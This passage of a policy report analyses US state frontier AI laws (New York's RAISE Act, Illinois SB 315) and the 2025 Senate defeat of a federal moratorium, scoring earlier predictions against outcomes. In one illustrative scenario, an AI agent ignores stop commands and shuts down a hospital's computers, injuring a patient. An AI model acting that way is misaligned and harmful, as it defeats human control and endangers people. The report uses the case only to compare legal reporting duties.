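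The article also described an outdated version of the bill. It criticised audits, whistleblower rules and fines of 5% to 15% of computing costs, none of which were in the version that passed. Its complaint that an audit and a separate standard of reasonableness were redundant therefore no longer applied.

Its estimate of the burden is more interesting. The author asked several AI models to read the bill and estimate the hours of work it would require. Their answers ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 in each later year. This is a weak method, as the spread suggests, and the draft was stricter than the law. But even the highest figure is small. At an assumed $200 an hour,

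2,810 × $200 = $562,000,

or about 0.6% of the $100 million in computing that a company had to spend before the bill applied to it. Taken at face value, the opponent's own numbers support Bores, whom the article quotes as saying that the bill "will not require many changes" for most AI companies. His forecast is untestable for the June bill and open for the final law. OpenAI did write a new governance document to match the state laws, but that is a modest change.

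#### Too much power for officials

*New York's RAISE Act expands executive power over AI*, from the libertarian Reason Foundation, objected that the June bill gave the Attorney General "extraordinary discretion" to decide what counted as an unreasonable risk. This was overstated, because the Attorney General could only sue, and a judge would have decided whether the risk was unreasonable. But she would have chosen which releases to challenge, and the bill, unlike SB 1047, gave the court no list of factors to weigh, so developers would have had little idea in advance which risks a court would find unreasonable.

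The amendments fixed that problem by removing the ban. They also gave an executive office, DIGIT, the power to write new reporting rules, which fits the foundation's broader worry about officials making policy in place of legislators. It is not yet clear whether DIGIT will use this power aggressively, because the law has not taken effect.

### What supporters and observers expected

Supporters hoped that New York would follow California's law with a stronger one. In November 2025, Americans for Responsible Innovation cited the RAISE Act as an example of what SB 53 lacked, because it required companies to have reasonable safeguards and avoid unreasonably dangerous releases. Within weeks, Hochul and the sponsors agreed to drop those provisions.

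The sponsors called the result an enormous win. In the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), they listed what the act adds to SB 53, including the new office, the 72-hour deadline, the $3 million fine for repeat violations and the more detailed safety plans. The list is mostly accurate, but its mention of wider access to incident reports could mislead, because the act exempts these reports from public-records requests and widens access only for government agencies. They did not mention the ban they had lost or the tenfold cut in fines.

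The expectation of a stronger second law was only weakly met. New York's act is somewhat stricter than SB 53 on deadlines, fines and the regulator's powers, but it has no whistleblower section, and it is not the different kind of law that supporters had praised in November. The act could become considerably stronger than SB 53 if DIGIT uses its rule-making power fully, but nobody can know yet whether that will happen.

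Observers expected Hochul either to veto the bill or to have it rewritten to match California's. According to MultiState, speculation about a veto lasted until the day she signed. The prediction of a rewrite was correct. Predicting "a veto or a rewrite" deserves only modest credit, since New York's governors often negotiate changes before signing. Predicting that the new text would come largely from SB 53 was harder before that bill became law in September 2025.

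Even most of the RAISE Act's legislative findings match California's, as Phillips-Robins and Singer note. They concluded in February 2026 that the worst fears about conflicting frontier AI laws had not come true. Illinois later complicated that conclusion by requiring audits.

### The campaign against Alex Bores

The sponsors said that technology lobbyists and venture capitalists had spent millions trying to kill or weaken the bill. The fight then moved to the Democratic primary for a Manhattan congressional seat, in which Bores was a candidate. In November 2025, Leading the Future, a political committee funded by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others, announced that it would work to defeat Bores, its first named target.

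The committee argued that state laws like the RAISE Act would slow American companies and help China. It expected that heavy spending could keep Bores, the bill's author, out of Congress. Bores expected the spending to help him, and said he would pass the committee's threats on to voters, many of whom distrust large technology companies.

The committee's claim about China can't be tested, because the committee was attacking the June bill and the final law removed the provisions that might have slowed a release. A single primary also can't show whether voters wanted the RAISE Act, because several well-known candidates were competing for the seat in June 2026 and few people choose a member of Congress because of one state law on AI.

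A campaign of this kind also warns other legislators. If deterrence was part of the aim, it did not fully work, since Illinois approved a bill with mandatory audits in 2026, though no one can count the bills that legislators decided not to introduce.

### Preparing for January 2027

New York spent the autumn setting up the offices that will run the law. On 21 September Hochul announced that Marc Gilman would be deputy director for the RAISE Act and DIGIT's first full-time employee, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* (2026). Finance.ua reports that he had been general counsel at Theta Lake, a compliance technology company. Other Department of Financial Services staff were already working on the law, and Hochul promised more full-time hires over the following weeks and months. The state had not said how large the office would be.

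She also correctly predicted that companies would start registering in November. DIGIT opened its registration portal on 10 November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Large developers have until 1 January to register. The Paypers (2026) reports that a state spokesperson would not explain how the state would act against companies that failed to do so.

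At the same time, Hochul opened a research centre at Binghamton University to evaluate advanced AI systems independently and help DIGIT review companies' frameworks. The centre has $55 million in donations and capital, according to The Paypers. *New York launches AI safety research center at Binghamton University* (2026) reports that its network includes more than 80 scientists.

The centre partly addresses Phillips-Robins and Singer's criticism that neither state's law specifies what officials should do with the reports they receive. Eighty scientists could read a handful of frameworks closely. But the act doesn't require companies to give the centre access to their models, so the centre may have to judge many safeguards from written descriptions.

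On 17 November Attorney General James announced a unit to enforce the RAISE Act and other AI safety laws. EconoTimes reports that Cristy Phillips, a former special counsel in the office's Economic Justice Division, will lead it, and that the unit will also help other investigators and propose policy. The unit was still hiring. California's Justice Department had expected to need eight staff for SB 53, so a dedicated unit is a reasonable sign that New York intends to enforce the law, though not that it will win cases.

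Hochul already wants to go further. Spangler (2026) reports in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* that she said the state could require safeguards such as a "kill switch". Infobae's *Multas de hasta USD 3 millones y reportes en 72 horas* (2026) describes the switch as a way to isolate or shut down an advanced model that is out of control. Even the June bill had no such requirement. DIGIT's power to add duties covers reporting and publication, so a kill switch would probably need a new law. This report gives no verdict on the idea because Hochul said only that the state "could" require it.

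The first evidence on the open predictions should be the published list of registered developers, early in 2027. If a well-known laboratory is missing from the list, it may have withdrawn from New York, fallen outside the definition or ignored the law. Under current guidance, companies have 30 days after each calendar quarter to send DIGIT their internal risk summaries, according to National Law Review. Those for the first quarter of 2027 are therefore due by the end of April, but the public won't see them. DIGIT's first annual report, with anonymised figures on incidents and any recommended changes to the act, isn't due until 2028, a year after California's.

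## Illinois and other states: the fifty-state patchwork prediction

Illinois became the third state with a frontier AI law in July 2026. That year, opponents of state regulation repeatedly predicted a patchwork, in which every state writes its own rules and one company has to follow dozens of different sets. The American Innovators Network, a start-up lobby group, had warned in 2025 of 50 separate compliance regimes.

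Matt Schruers, who heads the technology trade group CCIA, gave a fuller version of the prediction at a Washington panel on 1 December 2026. Keith reports that Schruers pointed to online safety laws that require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal data they could use to do it. Schruers also worried that states would define AI products differently. He thought the costs would be hardest on smaller businesses, and that some services might withdraw from the most difficult states.

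The patchwork argument conflates two problems. State laws might conflict, so that obeying one means breaking another, or they might only add up, so that a company can obey them all but pays a little more for each state. A conflict is much worse, because a company can't resolve it by spending more.

### What CCIA counted

CCIA's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted, according to Broadband Breakfast. About 12% of the bills became law, an average of 2.6 per state. Using the number of bills introduced as a count of the rules companies must obey would overstate the total almost ninefold.

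Very few of these laws regulate frontier developers. In October 2026 the American Enterprise Institute named three states with frontier laws: California, New York and Illinois. Only California's SB 53 could have been among Wagener's 131, because he published his analysis in November 2025 and Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act a month later. The rest of the 131 deal with other uses of AI. Phillips-Robins and Singer mention algorithmic discrimination and child safety as subjects of the feared patchwork. A count of laws also doesn't measure how much they conflict, since two states that pass identical laws add two to the total.

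Wagener's other figure, the $600 billion that preemption would supposedly save the federal government through 2035, depends on his assumptions about how fast businesses adopt AI and how much more productive it makes them. About 94% of it is extra tax revenue. For a sense of what that requires, suppose the government collects 17 cents in tax on each extra dollar of output, roughly its recent share of the economy. Then the economy would have to produce

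$561 billion ÷ 0.17 = $3.3 trillion

more through 2035, or about $330 billion a year. That is around 1% of the US economy. State AI laws would therefore have to hold output down by about 1%, on average, for a decade.

A state law could slow AI adoption, for example by making hospitals and banks afraid to use AI at all. The three frontier laws are unlikely to do this. They put duties on a handful of developers and none on the businesses that adopt AI, so they could slow adoption only indirectly, through higher prices or later releases. Even if $600 billion is a sound estimate for all state AI laws, it seems a mistake to use it against SB 53 or similar laws.

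### Illinois SB 315

The Illinois Senate passed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 21 May 2026, and the legislature adopted the final text on 29 May (Digital Policy Alert, *Cybersecurity regulation in Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB0315)*). The votes were 110 to 0 in the House and 52 to 5 in the Senate, according to the website Anintent, which attributes the tallies to NBC News. Governor JB Pritzker signed the bill on 6 July despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state laws on AI developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*).

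Republicans had helped shape the law. Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* reports that late amendments addressed concerns from Senate Republicans, Anthropic, the state's emergency management agency and a group it calls Secure AI. The amendments clarified who could act as an auditor, what an audit should include and how to protect companies' secrets. Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026) later presented the law to constituents as a needed safeguard.

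#### The audits

Most of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* repeats California's and New York's laws. Its main addition is a yearly audit, for which a large frontier developer must hire an outside auditor with relevant expertise. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result.

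The company must give the auditor access to all the material the auditor reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the company has published. The company may require the auditor to read it on the premises and take no copies. The auditor then reports any material deviations from the law and assesses the company's internal controls. Within 30 days the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report, and send the redacted copy to the emergency management agency and the Attorney General.

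The act requires an audit of the company's compliance with only one section, which covers frameworks, transparency reports, summaries of internal risks and misleading statements. Levi and colleagues describe the audit more broadly, as covering all the company's obligations under the act. The duty to report incidents is in a different section, but an auditor could still examine how the company handles incidents, because its framework has to describe that.

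The Illinois audit addresses critics' complaint that SB 53 left the state to take companies' word for what they did. It helps less with vague promises, because an auditor would find it as hard as a court would to show that a company had broken one.

It is also unclear what auditors will measure companies against. The act refers to "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but frontier AI has few of either. Schruers raised this objection at the December panel. He said lawmakers should first define what an audit measures, and suggested borrowing from bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization. California's legislators had worried about the supply of auditors, so the audit clause they later dropped from SB 53 would have started only in 2030. This was meant to give what the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called a "nascent industry"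 time to grow, and it was two years more than Illinois allows.

#### 2027 or 2028?

Accounts differ on when the law takes effect. Rewind 93.5 reported that legislators had moved the effective date from 2027 to 2028. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* gave January 2027 for the law as a whole and January 2028 for audits and "transparency reporting". The statute sets dates for some duties. The rest follow the Illinois default, under which bills passed before June normally take effect the following 1 January.

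| Duty under SB 315 | Start |
|---|---|
| Disclosure statement and fees | 1 January 2027 |
| Incident reports | 1 January 2027, by default |
| Transparency reports on new models | 1 January 2027, by default |
| Summaries of risks from internal use | 1 January 2027, by default |
| Published framework | 1 January 2028 |
| Yearly audit | 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, if later |
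| First official summary of incidents | By 1 January 2029 |

In 2027 a large developer must summarise in its transparency report the risk assessments it made under its framework, but Illinois doesn't require it to have a framework until 2028. This should matter little in practice, because California already requires one.

### Do the three laws conflict?

The table compares the Illinois act with California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53, 2025) and the final text of New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. The last column lists what a company must do to comply with all three.

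| Subject | California | New York | Illinois | To obey all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier model | Over 10^26 operations | Same | Same | One test |
| Large developer | Over $500 million in revenue | Same | Same | One test |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | Report within 72 hours |
| Who receives them | Cal OES | DIGIT | Emergency management agency and Attorney General | Send four copies |
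| Maximum fine | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | Fines add up |
| Outside audit | None | None | Yearly from 2028 | One audit |
| Registration | None | Every two years, with fees | Every year, with fees | Two filings, two fees |
| Special whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes | Protect everyone alike |
| Federal rules accepted instead | For incident reports | For incident reports | For the act more broadly, but only if they require audits | Depends on the federal rule |

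A company can comply with all three laws despite these differences. Reporting within 72 hours also meets the 15-day deadline, and no state forbids an audit that another requires. One transparency report can satisfy all three laws because they list the same contents, although Illinois also requires the risk summaries to be machine-readable. This helps companies because the number of reports will grow with the number of models. The law firm Crowell & Moring cites projections of about 30 models trained with more than 10^26 operations by 2027 and over 200 by 2030.

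The federal clause comes closest to causing trouble. If Congress or an agency created a reporting rule without audits, California and New York could accept it as a substitute for their own incident rules, but Illinois could not. Even then, a company would only have to keep filing in Illinois.

Lawyers have sometimes overstated how much the state laws differ. Levi and colleagues attributed to New York's law a $100 million computing-cost test and a 100-person casualty threshold, both of which the state had dropped in March. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says Illinois goes beyond California by requiring an anonymous internal channel for whistleblowers, with monthly updates and quarterly briefings for directors, but California's SB 53 requires all of that too. Opponents could fairly reply that if specialist law firms make mistakes about three nearly identical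 statutes, keeping up with them is a burden.

#### One incident, three states

Suppose a large developer sells a model in all three states. At 9 a.m. on Monday 1 March 2027 it learns that an agent running on the model has ignored commands to stop and has shut down a hospital's computers, and that a patient suffered an injury as a result. All three laws list this kind of event, a loss of control causing bodily injury, in the same words. The company now has these deadlines:

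| Deadline | Who must hear from the company |
|---|---|
| Tuesday 2 March, 9 a.m. | The police or another suitable authority, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Thursday 4 March, 9 a.m. | DIGIT in New York; the emergency management agency and the Attorney General in Illinois |
| Tuesday 16 March | Cal OES in California |

Each state requires the incident's date, the reasons it qualifies and a short, plain description. The official reporting forms must also cover whether the incident involved internal use of the model. The company's lawyers can write one statement and send it to all four offices by Thursday morning. This adds three copies and perhaps some differences in the online forms to the work of complying with New York's law alone.

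If the company told nobody, each state could fine it up to $1 million for a first violation, or $3 million in total. For a repeat violation in every state the total would be

$1 million + $3 million + $3 million = $7 million,

which is 0.014% of revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion a year.

Cases like the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face would be harder, because it was debatable whether that attack was a reportable incident. Cal OES decided that it wasn't, but officials in New York or Illinois could read the same words differently, and companies would then have different duties under identical statutes. A cautious company would report to every state, while a less cautious one that told only New York or only California would have to explain to that state why it hadn't told the other.

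### Why the laws converged

New York legislators adopted most of SB 53's definitions in the RAISE Act, and Illinois legislators borrowed from both laws. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* points out that even the exceptions to "catastrophic risk" are the same. The Illinois registration rules follow New York's nearly word for word, including the ownership thresholds and the daily penalty. They also repeat what looks like a drafting mistake, since the New York and Illinois acts both penalise anyone who operates a "large frontier model" without registering, but neither defines that term.

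The Illinois legislature chose the text closest to California's over less compatible designs. Another bill in the General Assembly would have treated developers as compliant with part of the law if they accepted the European Union's safety requirements or signed a suitable agreement with a federal agency. It used terms from New York's stricter June 2025 bill, such as "safety and security protocol".

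Governors also helped make state laws more alike. Newsom had offered SB 53 as a blueprint for other states, and Hochul used her bargaining power to bring New York's bill into line with it. In a signing memo that Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reproduces, she called the changes "certain clarifications". The phrase understated the agreement, which cut the maximum fines by 90%, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

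States may also have seen similar laws as a defence against federal preemption. In October 2025, before Hochul signed the RAISE Act, MultiState (2025), which tracks state legislation, suggested that matching laws in two large states could better withstand preemption. Similar laws make it harder to argue to Congress that companies face fifty different sets of rules.

Companies also asked for similar laws across states. OpenAI lobbied Hochul to match California's law, and Anthropic's concerns led to changes in the Illinois bill. Anthropic had also published a model transparency framework, which CSIS describes as a recommendation to legislators at any level of government. CSIS finds that the laws that passed mostly mirrored what the industry already did. The states therefore agree partly because they chose a standard the largest companies could accept. The lack of a patchwork is less reassuring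 to anyone who thinks that standard is too low.

### The evidence against convergence

Each new law has also added requirements. New York took California's text and added registration, fees and a much shorter deadline. Illinois kept those and added audits. A company has to meet the strictest version of every duty, so its compliance work can grow with each new state even if no two laws conflict.

Fees show how this could become expensive. New York has budgeted $10.4 million to implement its act. If all fifty states spent that much and five companies shared the bills equally, each company would pay

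50 × $10.4 million ÷ 5 = $104 million.

That would be about 0.2% of revenue for a company with $50 billion a year, but over 20% for one just over the $500 million threshold. The case is deliberately extreme, because smaller states would spend less and California charges no fee. Still, it supports a single national office better than anything in the conflict version of the patchwork claim.

Audits could add up in the same way. A company can't satisfy any of the three laws by complying with another state's law. If a second state required audits, a company might have to pay for two reviews of almost identical duties, unless that state accepted the Illinois report.

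In February 2026 Phillips-Robins and Singer judged that the feared proliferation of state rules had largely failed to appear. Since then law firms have disagreed about Illinois. Levi and colleagues call its act part of an "emerging patchwork", while McDermott called the bill "closely aligned" with the other two laws. McDermott's description fits the text better. As of early December 2026, frontier developers' duties under state law have accumulated, as the milder prediction held, but they are still few, and the predicted conflicts between state laws have not occurred. Nobody gave a date for the prediction of fifty state regimes, so it is still open. Three states had enacted frontier laws a little over fourteen months after Newsom signed SB 53.

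#### Chatbots, automated decisions and Connecticut

The patchwork argument is stronger outside frontier law. Some states regulate chatbots that talk to children, and others regulate companies that use AI to make decisions about people, as Colorado did before rewriting its law in May 2026. These states have no common template comparable to SB 53. Schruers's example of age checks that conflict with privacy rules comes from these other areas of AI law, as does his concern for small businesses, which the frontier laws mostly don't cover.

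Connecticut enacted a broad AI law, SB 5, in 2026. CCIA opposed it at a hearing in March, and in May its state policy manager, Kyle Sepe, asked Governor Ned Lamont to veto it, warning that the bill "risks creating a fragmented regulatory environment", Broadband Breakfast reports. Lamont signed it. Sepe's warning is too hedged to score as a prediction, but the law does show that a governor's wish to keep state laws consistent, which had a large influence in New York, can't be relied on everywhere.

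Frontier AI regulation and chatbot regulation may not stay separate, because the largest chatbot providers are often also frontier developers. An Illinois bill by Representative Daniel Didech, the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, would cover both. As introduced, it would require frontier developers and large chatbot providers to publish a plan on public safety and child protection, and large frontier developers to be audited. If states start combining the subjects this way, they will have much less shared text to copy.

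### Bills still pending

Michigan's HB 4668 would also require audits. CSIS wrote in June 2026 that the bill was not close to passing and might lose its audit clause first, as SB 53 did. The bill's mid-2025 version applied to developers that had spent at least $100 million on training, regardless of revenue. If Michigan kept that threshold, a well-funded start-up could face the full set of duties there and only the lighter ones in the other three states. That would depart further from the common template than another audit requirement would. Massachusetts's S. 2630 is closer to California's law and would only require developers to disclose whether they had used outside evaluators.

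In Utah, Representative Doug Fiefia plans to reintroduce the bill he withdrew in early 2026. Keith reports that Fiefia told the December panel that legislators were considering mandatory audits and how to prevent conflicts of interest when companies pick and pay their own auditors. California's official advisers have recommended independent testing. The states could therefore agree on outside checks too, but at a stricter level than in 2025.

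### Sharing reports between states

States could reduce duplication and learn more by sharing reports with each other. Narayan suggested that New York use the financial regulators' platform for this. Narayan is mainly concerned with models that companies run internally, sometimes with fewer safeguards than the public versions. Most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on an unreleased research model.

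New York's law gives officials the most freedom to share reports. DIGIT may send both incident reports and summaries of internal risks to "other governmental entities", a phrase broad enough to include other states. California and Illinois let officials pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and "appropriate state agencies", which probably means their own agencies. Neither law mentions passing on the internal-risk summaries. New York might therefore be able to send its reports to California and Illinois, but it could not be sure of getting any back unless those states changed their laws.

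## The 2025 moratorium on state AI laws and its 99 to 1 defeat

On 22 May 2025, four months before Newsom signed SB 53, the House of Representatives passed the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, President Trump's tax and spending bill, by 215 votes to 214, with one member voting present. Section 43201(c) of the bill would have stopped states from enforcing laws like SB 53 for ten years.

The section would have barred enforcement of state laws "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models and systems (Poynter, 2025). It also covered automated decision systems, so it went well beyond frontier models (McDermott Will & Emery, *House Budget Reconciliation Bill Would Delay State AI Regulation*). Some supporters said it spared laws that apply to everyone, such as consumer protection rules. Weil (2025), in *The House Reconciliation Bill’s AI Preemption Clearly Violates the Byrd Rule*, found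 no support for this in the text, which exempted criminal law. He called it unprecedented for Congress to preempt so much state law without replacing it with any substantial federal policy.

### Why Republicans used a budget bill

Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, in which senators block a vote by prolonging debate. Republicans held 53 seats. The budget reconciliation procedure limits debate on certain tax and spending bills, so a simple majority can pass them.

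Putting the moratorium in the budget bill suited the industry, according to MultiState's *Congress’ Plan to Break Up the Patchwork of State AI Laws*. Companies had spent years failing to find 60 votes for a national privacy law. Many onlookers had doubted that AI preemption could pass either, because legislators would first have to agree on federal AI rules. The budget bill required neither 60 votes nor that agreement. It also put pressure on Republicans who disliked the moratorium, since few of them would want to defeat Trump's tax cuts over a clause about AI.

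The obstacle was the Byrd rule, which keeps unrelated policy out of reconciliation bills. Each provision must change federal spending or revenue, and the change can't be "merely incidental" to some other aim. A provision that has no real budget effect of its own can still survive if it is a necessary term or condition of a provision that does. The Senate's nonpartisan parliamentarian hears arguments from both parties and advises which provisions break the rule. Any senator can object to those provisions on the floor, and keeping them then takes 60 votes.

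The House had attached its ban to $500 million for updating the Commerce Department's computer systems. Weil argued that nobody could seriously call a decade without state AI regulation a necessary condition of that spending. In 2021 the parliamentarian had advised against Democrats' minimum-wage increase and immigration measures, both of which would have had a clearer effect on the budget.

In *Briefly analyzing the 10-year moratorium amendment*, a forum post of 28 May, RobertM (2025) thought it "pretty likely" that the parliamentarian's vetting would remove the ban before the Senate took up the bill. If it didn't, RobertM thought an objection on the floor would probably succeed. Senators had raised about 85 such objections since 1985 and won 73 of them, and Senator Ed Markey of Massachusetts had already promised to raise one. IAPP quotes an advocate of the moratorium who also doubted that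 it would survive.

The historical record was less helpful than it looked because senators probably object mostly when they expect to win, and because Republicans still had a month to rewrite the clause.

### The tie to broadband money

Ted Cruz of Texas, the Republican chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, rewrote the moratorium before the parliamentarian had ruled on the House text. His committee's version of 5 June made it a condition of funding from BEAD, the federal broadband grant programme, which would receive an extra $500 million. States could keep enforcing their AI laws if they gave up the money. Tying the moratorium to federal spending gave it a much better chance under the Byrd rule.

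On 21 June the parliamentarian, Elizabeth MacDonough, cleared this version. Inside Global Tech (2025), a blog by the law firm Covington, called her ruling a surprise, although Covington thought that Cruz's changes had made approval more likely and that the House version would probably have failed her review.

The argument then moved to how much money was at stake. Cruz said that a state enforcing its AI laws would lose only its share of the new $500 million. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, said that it could lose its share of the whole $42.45 billion programme. If fifty states divided each sum equally, each would get

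$500 million ÷ 50 = $10 million, or

$42.45 billion ÷ 50 = $849 million.

California could easily have given up $10 million to keep SB 53. But on Cantwell's reading the condition was close to a ban, because few states could have turned down $849 million.

On 25 June, Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz Revises AI Moratorium, Claims it Doesn’t Target BEAD Funding* (2025) reported that Cruz had revised the text again and relabelled it a "voluntary" and "temporary pause". The next day, Axios' *Senators say parliamentarian has reopened AI pause review* (2025) reported that MacDonough wanted another rewrite.

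In *Two Byrd Rule Problems With the AI Moratorium*, a memo drafted that day, Arnold and Bullock (2025) thought a court would most likely read the clause as applying to all the BEAD money. They also found a less noticed problem in the clause's statement that no participating state "may enforce" its AI laws. Courts had let companies sue under similar wording in a 1978 airline law, so an AI company might have been able to get a state law blocked in court even if the Commerce Department withdrew no money.

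On 27 June MacDonough allowed the clause on condition that it affected only the new $500 million. Axios' *Senate parliamentarian approves revised state AI pause* (2025) calculated that four Republicans could strike it from the bill if every Democrat joined them. The same day, the Texas Tribune (2025) named four of the clause's strongest Republican opponents: Josh Hawley of Missouri, Ron Johnson of Wisconsin, Rand Paul of Kentucky and Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee. Cruz needed to win over at least one of them.

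### A compromise that lasted a day

He chose Blackburn, and on Sunday 29 June they agreed to shorten the moratorium from ten years to five and to exempt laws on children's online safety and on people's names, images and likenesses. Axios (2025) reported that Blackburn dropped her plan to strike the moratorium. Communications Daily (2025) reported that Senate Republicans "appeared closer to retaining" a version of it.

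The compromise, printed in full in the Congressional Record (2025), would have let participating states enforce general laws, such as those on child safety or the use of someone's voice, if those laws dealt with AI "without undue or disproportionate burden". It would not have protected a law like SB 53, which puts duties specifically on AI developers.

The text also didn't settle the argument about money. If a state accepted any of the new funds and then broke the pause, the Commerce Department could withdraw "grant funds awarded" to it, and the text didn't limit that phrase to the new funds. Cantwell therefore had good reason to say, as Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz, Cantwell Still at Odds on AI Moratorium and BEAD Funding* (2025) reported, that the older grants were still at risk. But a state could have protected its older grant by refusing the new money, which supports Cruz's description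 of the pause as voluntary.

R Street Institute's *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward* called the new language reasonable but warned that detailed exemptions tend to lead more and more groups to ask for their own, until nothing passes. Something similar happened to this deal. The Senate Commerce Committee's *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment* collected objections from groups that included a writers' union and a church media ministry. Andrews's *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through* reported that the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, thought the "burden" test might lead to many lawsuits.

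Blackburn withdrew her support late on Monday, less than 24 hours after the agreement. News From The States reported that she now considered the language unacceptable because it gave states less room to protect children than her proposed Kids Online Safety Act would. She joined Cantwell on an amendment to remove the whole section.

By then the Senate was in a vote-a-rama, an overnight series of votes on amendments. Cruz told colleagues that the compromise had been "set to pass" and that Trump had called it "a terrific agreement". He withdrew it and suggested that the Senate adopt Blackburn's amendment by voice vote, which records no names. Blackburn asked for a recorded vote. Shortly after 4 a.m. on 1 July, senators voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium, and Cruz was one of the 99.

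Thom Tillis of North Carolina cast the only vote to keep the moratorium. He had just announced his retirement, which he said left him free to "call balls and strikes as I see fit", the Daily Caller News Foundation reported. That remark was about retiring and doesn't explain his vote.

Cruz's claim that the deal would have passed "easily" is doubtful. News From The States reported that Hawley, Johnson and Jerry Moran of Kansas were expected to vote against the moratorium. If Paul had also remained opposed and all 47 members of the Democratic caucus had voted no, the compromise would have lost by 51 to 49, even with Blackburn's support. Cruz could have won by persuading one of those four Republicans, because the vice president breaks ties.

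### Why Republicans abandoned it

Many Republican officials were defending their own states' laws. Seventeen Republican governors and 40 attorneys general from both parties opposed the moratorium, as did the conservative Heritage Foundation and the liberal Center for American Progress, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*. The attorneys general called it "wholly destructive of reasonable state efforts" to prevent known harms, The National Law Review reports. Texas, Cruz's state, had just enacted a broad AI law that could have cost it some of the new money. Axios also reports that Republican senators worried about putting popular internet grants at risk.

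On the Senate floor Cruz blamed "outside interests", listing China, Governor Newsom, a teachers' union leader and other figures on the left. He did not list the Republican governors or the Heritage Foundation.

Republicans could oppose the moratorium on the grounds of child safety and creators' rights, whatever they thought of regulating industry in general. Blackburn represents Tennessee, which has a large music business, and had spent years on bills to protect children online and safeguard performers' likenesses. She told the Senate that Congress had failed to pass those bills while the states had acted.

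The moratorium was also causing trouble in the House. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, had voted for the bill in May but then said she would oppose it if the moratorium stayed in. The bill had passed by one vote, so her switch alone would have defeated it. The moratorium, which had at first benefited from being in a must-pass bill, now threatened that bill's passage.

### What the 99 votes measured

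Hung calls the Senate's decision a "clear rejection" of the ten-year moratorium. That describes the result fairly, but fewer senators had opposed the idea than the 99 to 1 vote suggests.

By the time senators voted, Cruz had withdrawn the compromise and recommended removing the older text. Voting to keep it would have meant defending a ten-year ban that its own author had abandoned, with a holiday approaching and a tax bill to finish. The 99 to 1 count was recorded only because Blackburn did not accept a voice vote.

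The earlier reporting gives a better estimate. Six Republicans had publicly opposed the moratorium or helped sponsor its removal: Blackburn, Hawley, Paul, Johnson, Moran and Susan Collins of Maine. Hendrix (2025), in *Proposed Federal Moratorium on State AI Laws Clears Hurdle in US Senate*, also listed Rick Scott of Florida and John Cornyn of Texas among those with concerns or doubts. Added to 47 Democratic votes, this makes

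47 + 6 = 53, or 47 + 8 = 55.

Another 44 to 46 senators therefore voted to strike a measure they had not been publicly fighting. Some may have disliked it privately, so the true opposition was probably somewhat larger than the public count, but it was much closer to a narrow majority than to unanimity.

Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025) reports that White House advisers David Sacks and Michael Kratsios had pushed for the moratorium and that it was a top priority for Microsoft and Meta. But only one senator was willing to go on record for it after the deal collapsed. Members usually try to show loyalty to a cause they expect to help them later, and here they saw no benefit in doing so.

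The vote is poor evidence of opposition to preemption in general. In *Blackburn Leads Effort to Remove AI Moratorium from Big Beautiful Bill* (Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, 2025), Blackburn objected to blocking states "until Congress passes federally preemptive legislation" on children's safety and privacy. She wanted federal rules before preemption, and Cantwell also wanted a national framework. Both senators rejected removing state protections without replacing them.

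The Senate also did not endorse frontier AI laws by striking the moratorium. A senator could easily have voted to strike it and still thought SB 1047 was a terrible bill. Blackburn did not list catastrophic risk among her reasons, and for a day she had accepted a deal that protected state laws on children and performers but not state laws on frontier models.

### Who predicted the result, and who predicted the reason

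People who expected the Byrd rule to stop the moratorium were mostly right that it would fail but wrong about why. The rule forced Cruz to abandon the House's outright ban, so Weil was probably right about that text, although MacDonough never publicly ruled on it. But Weil's list of ways around the rule left out the one Cruz used, which was to make the moratorium a condition of federal grants. That version passed MacDonough's review twice, and senators then removed it by an ordinary majority vote.

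| Date in 2025 | Forecast or assessment | Outcome | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | Weil: the House ban violates the Byrd rule | Right that it wouldn't become law | Partly right, since the rule forced a rewrite |
| 28 May | RobertM: vetting will probably remove it | Right that it would fail | Wrong, because a revised version survived vetting |
| 23 June | Inside Global Tech: Democrats and a few Republicans could strip it | No verdict, because it said only "could" | Right about the method |
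| 30 June | Communications Daily: Republicans appear closer to keeping a version | Wrong within hours | The deal it relied on collapsed |

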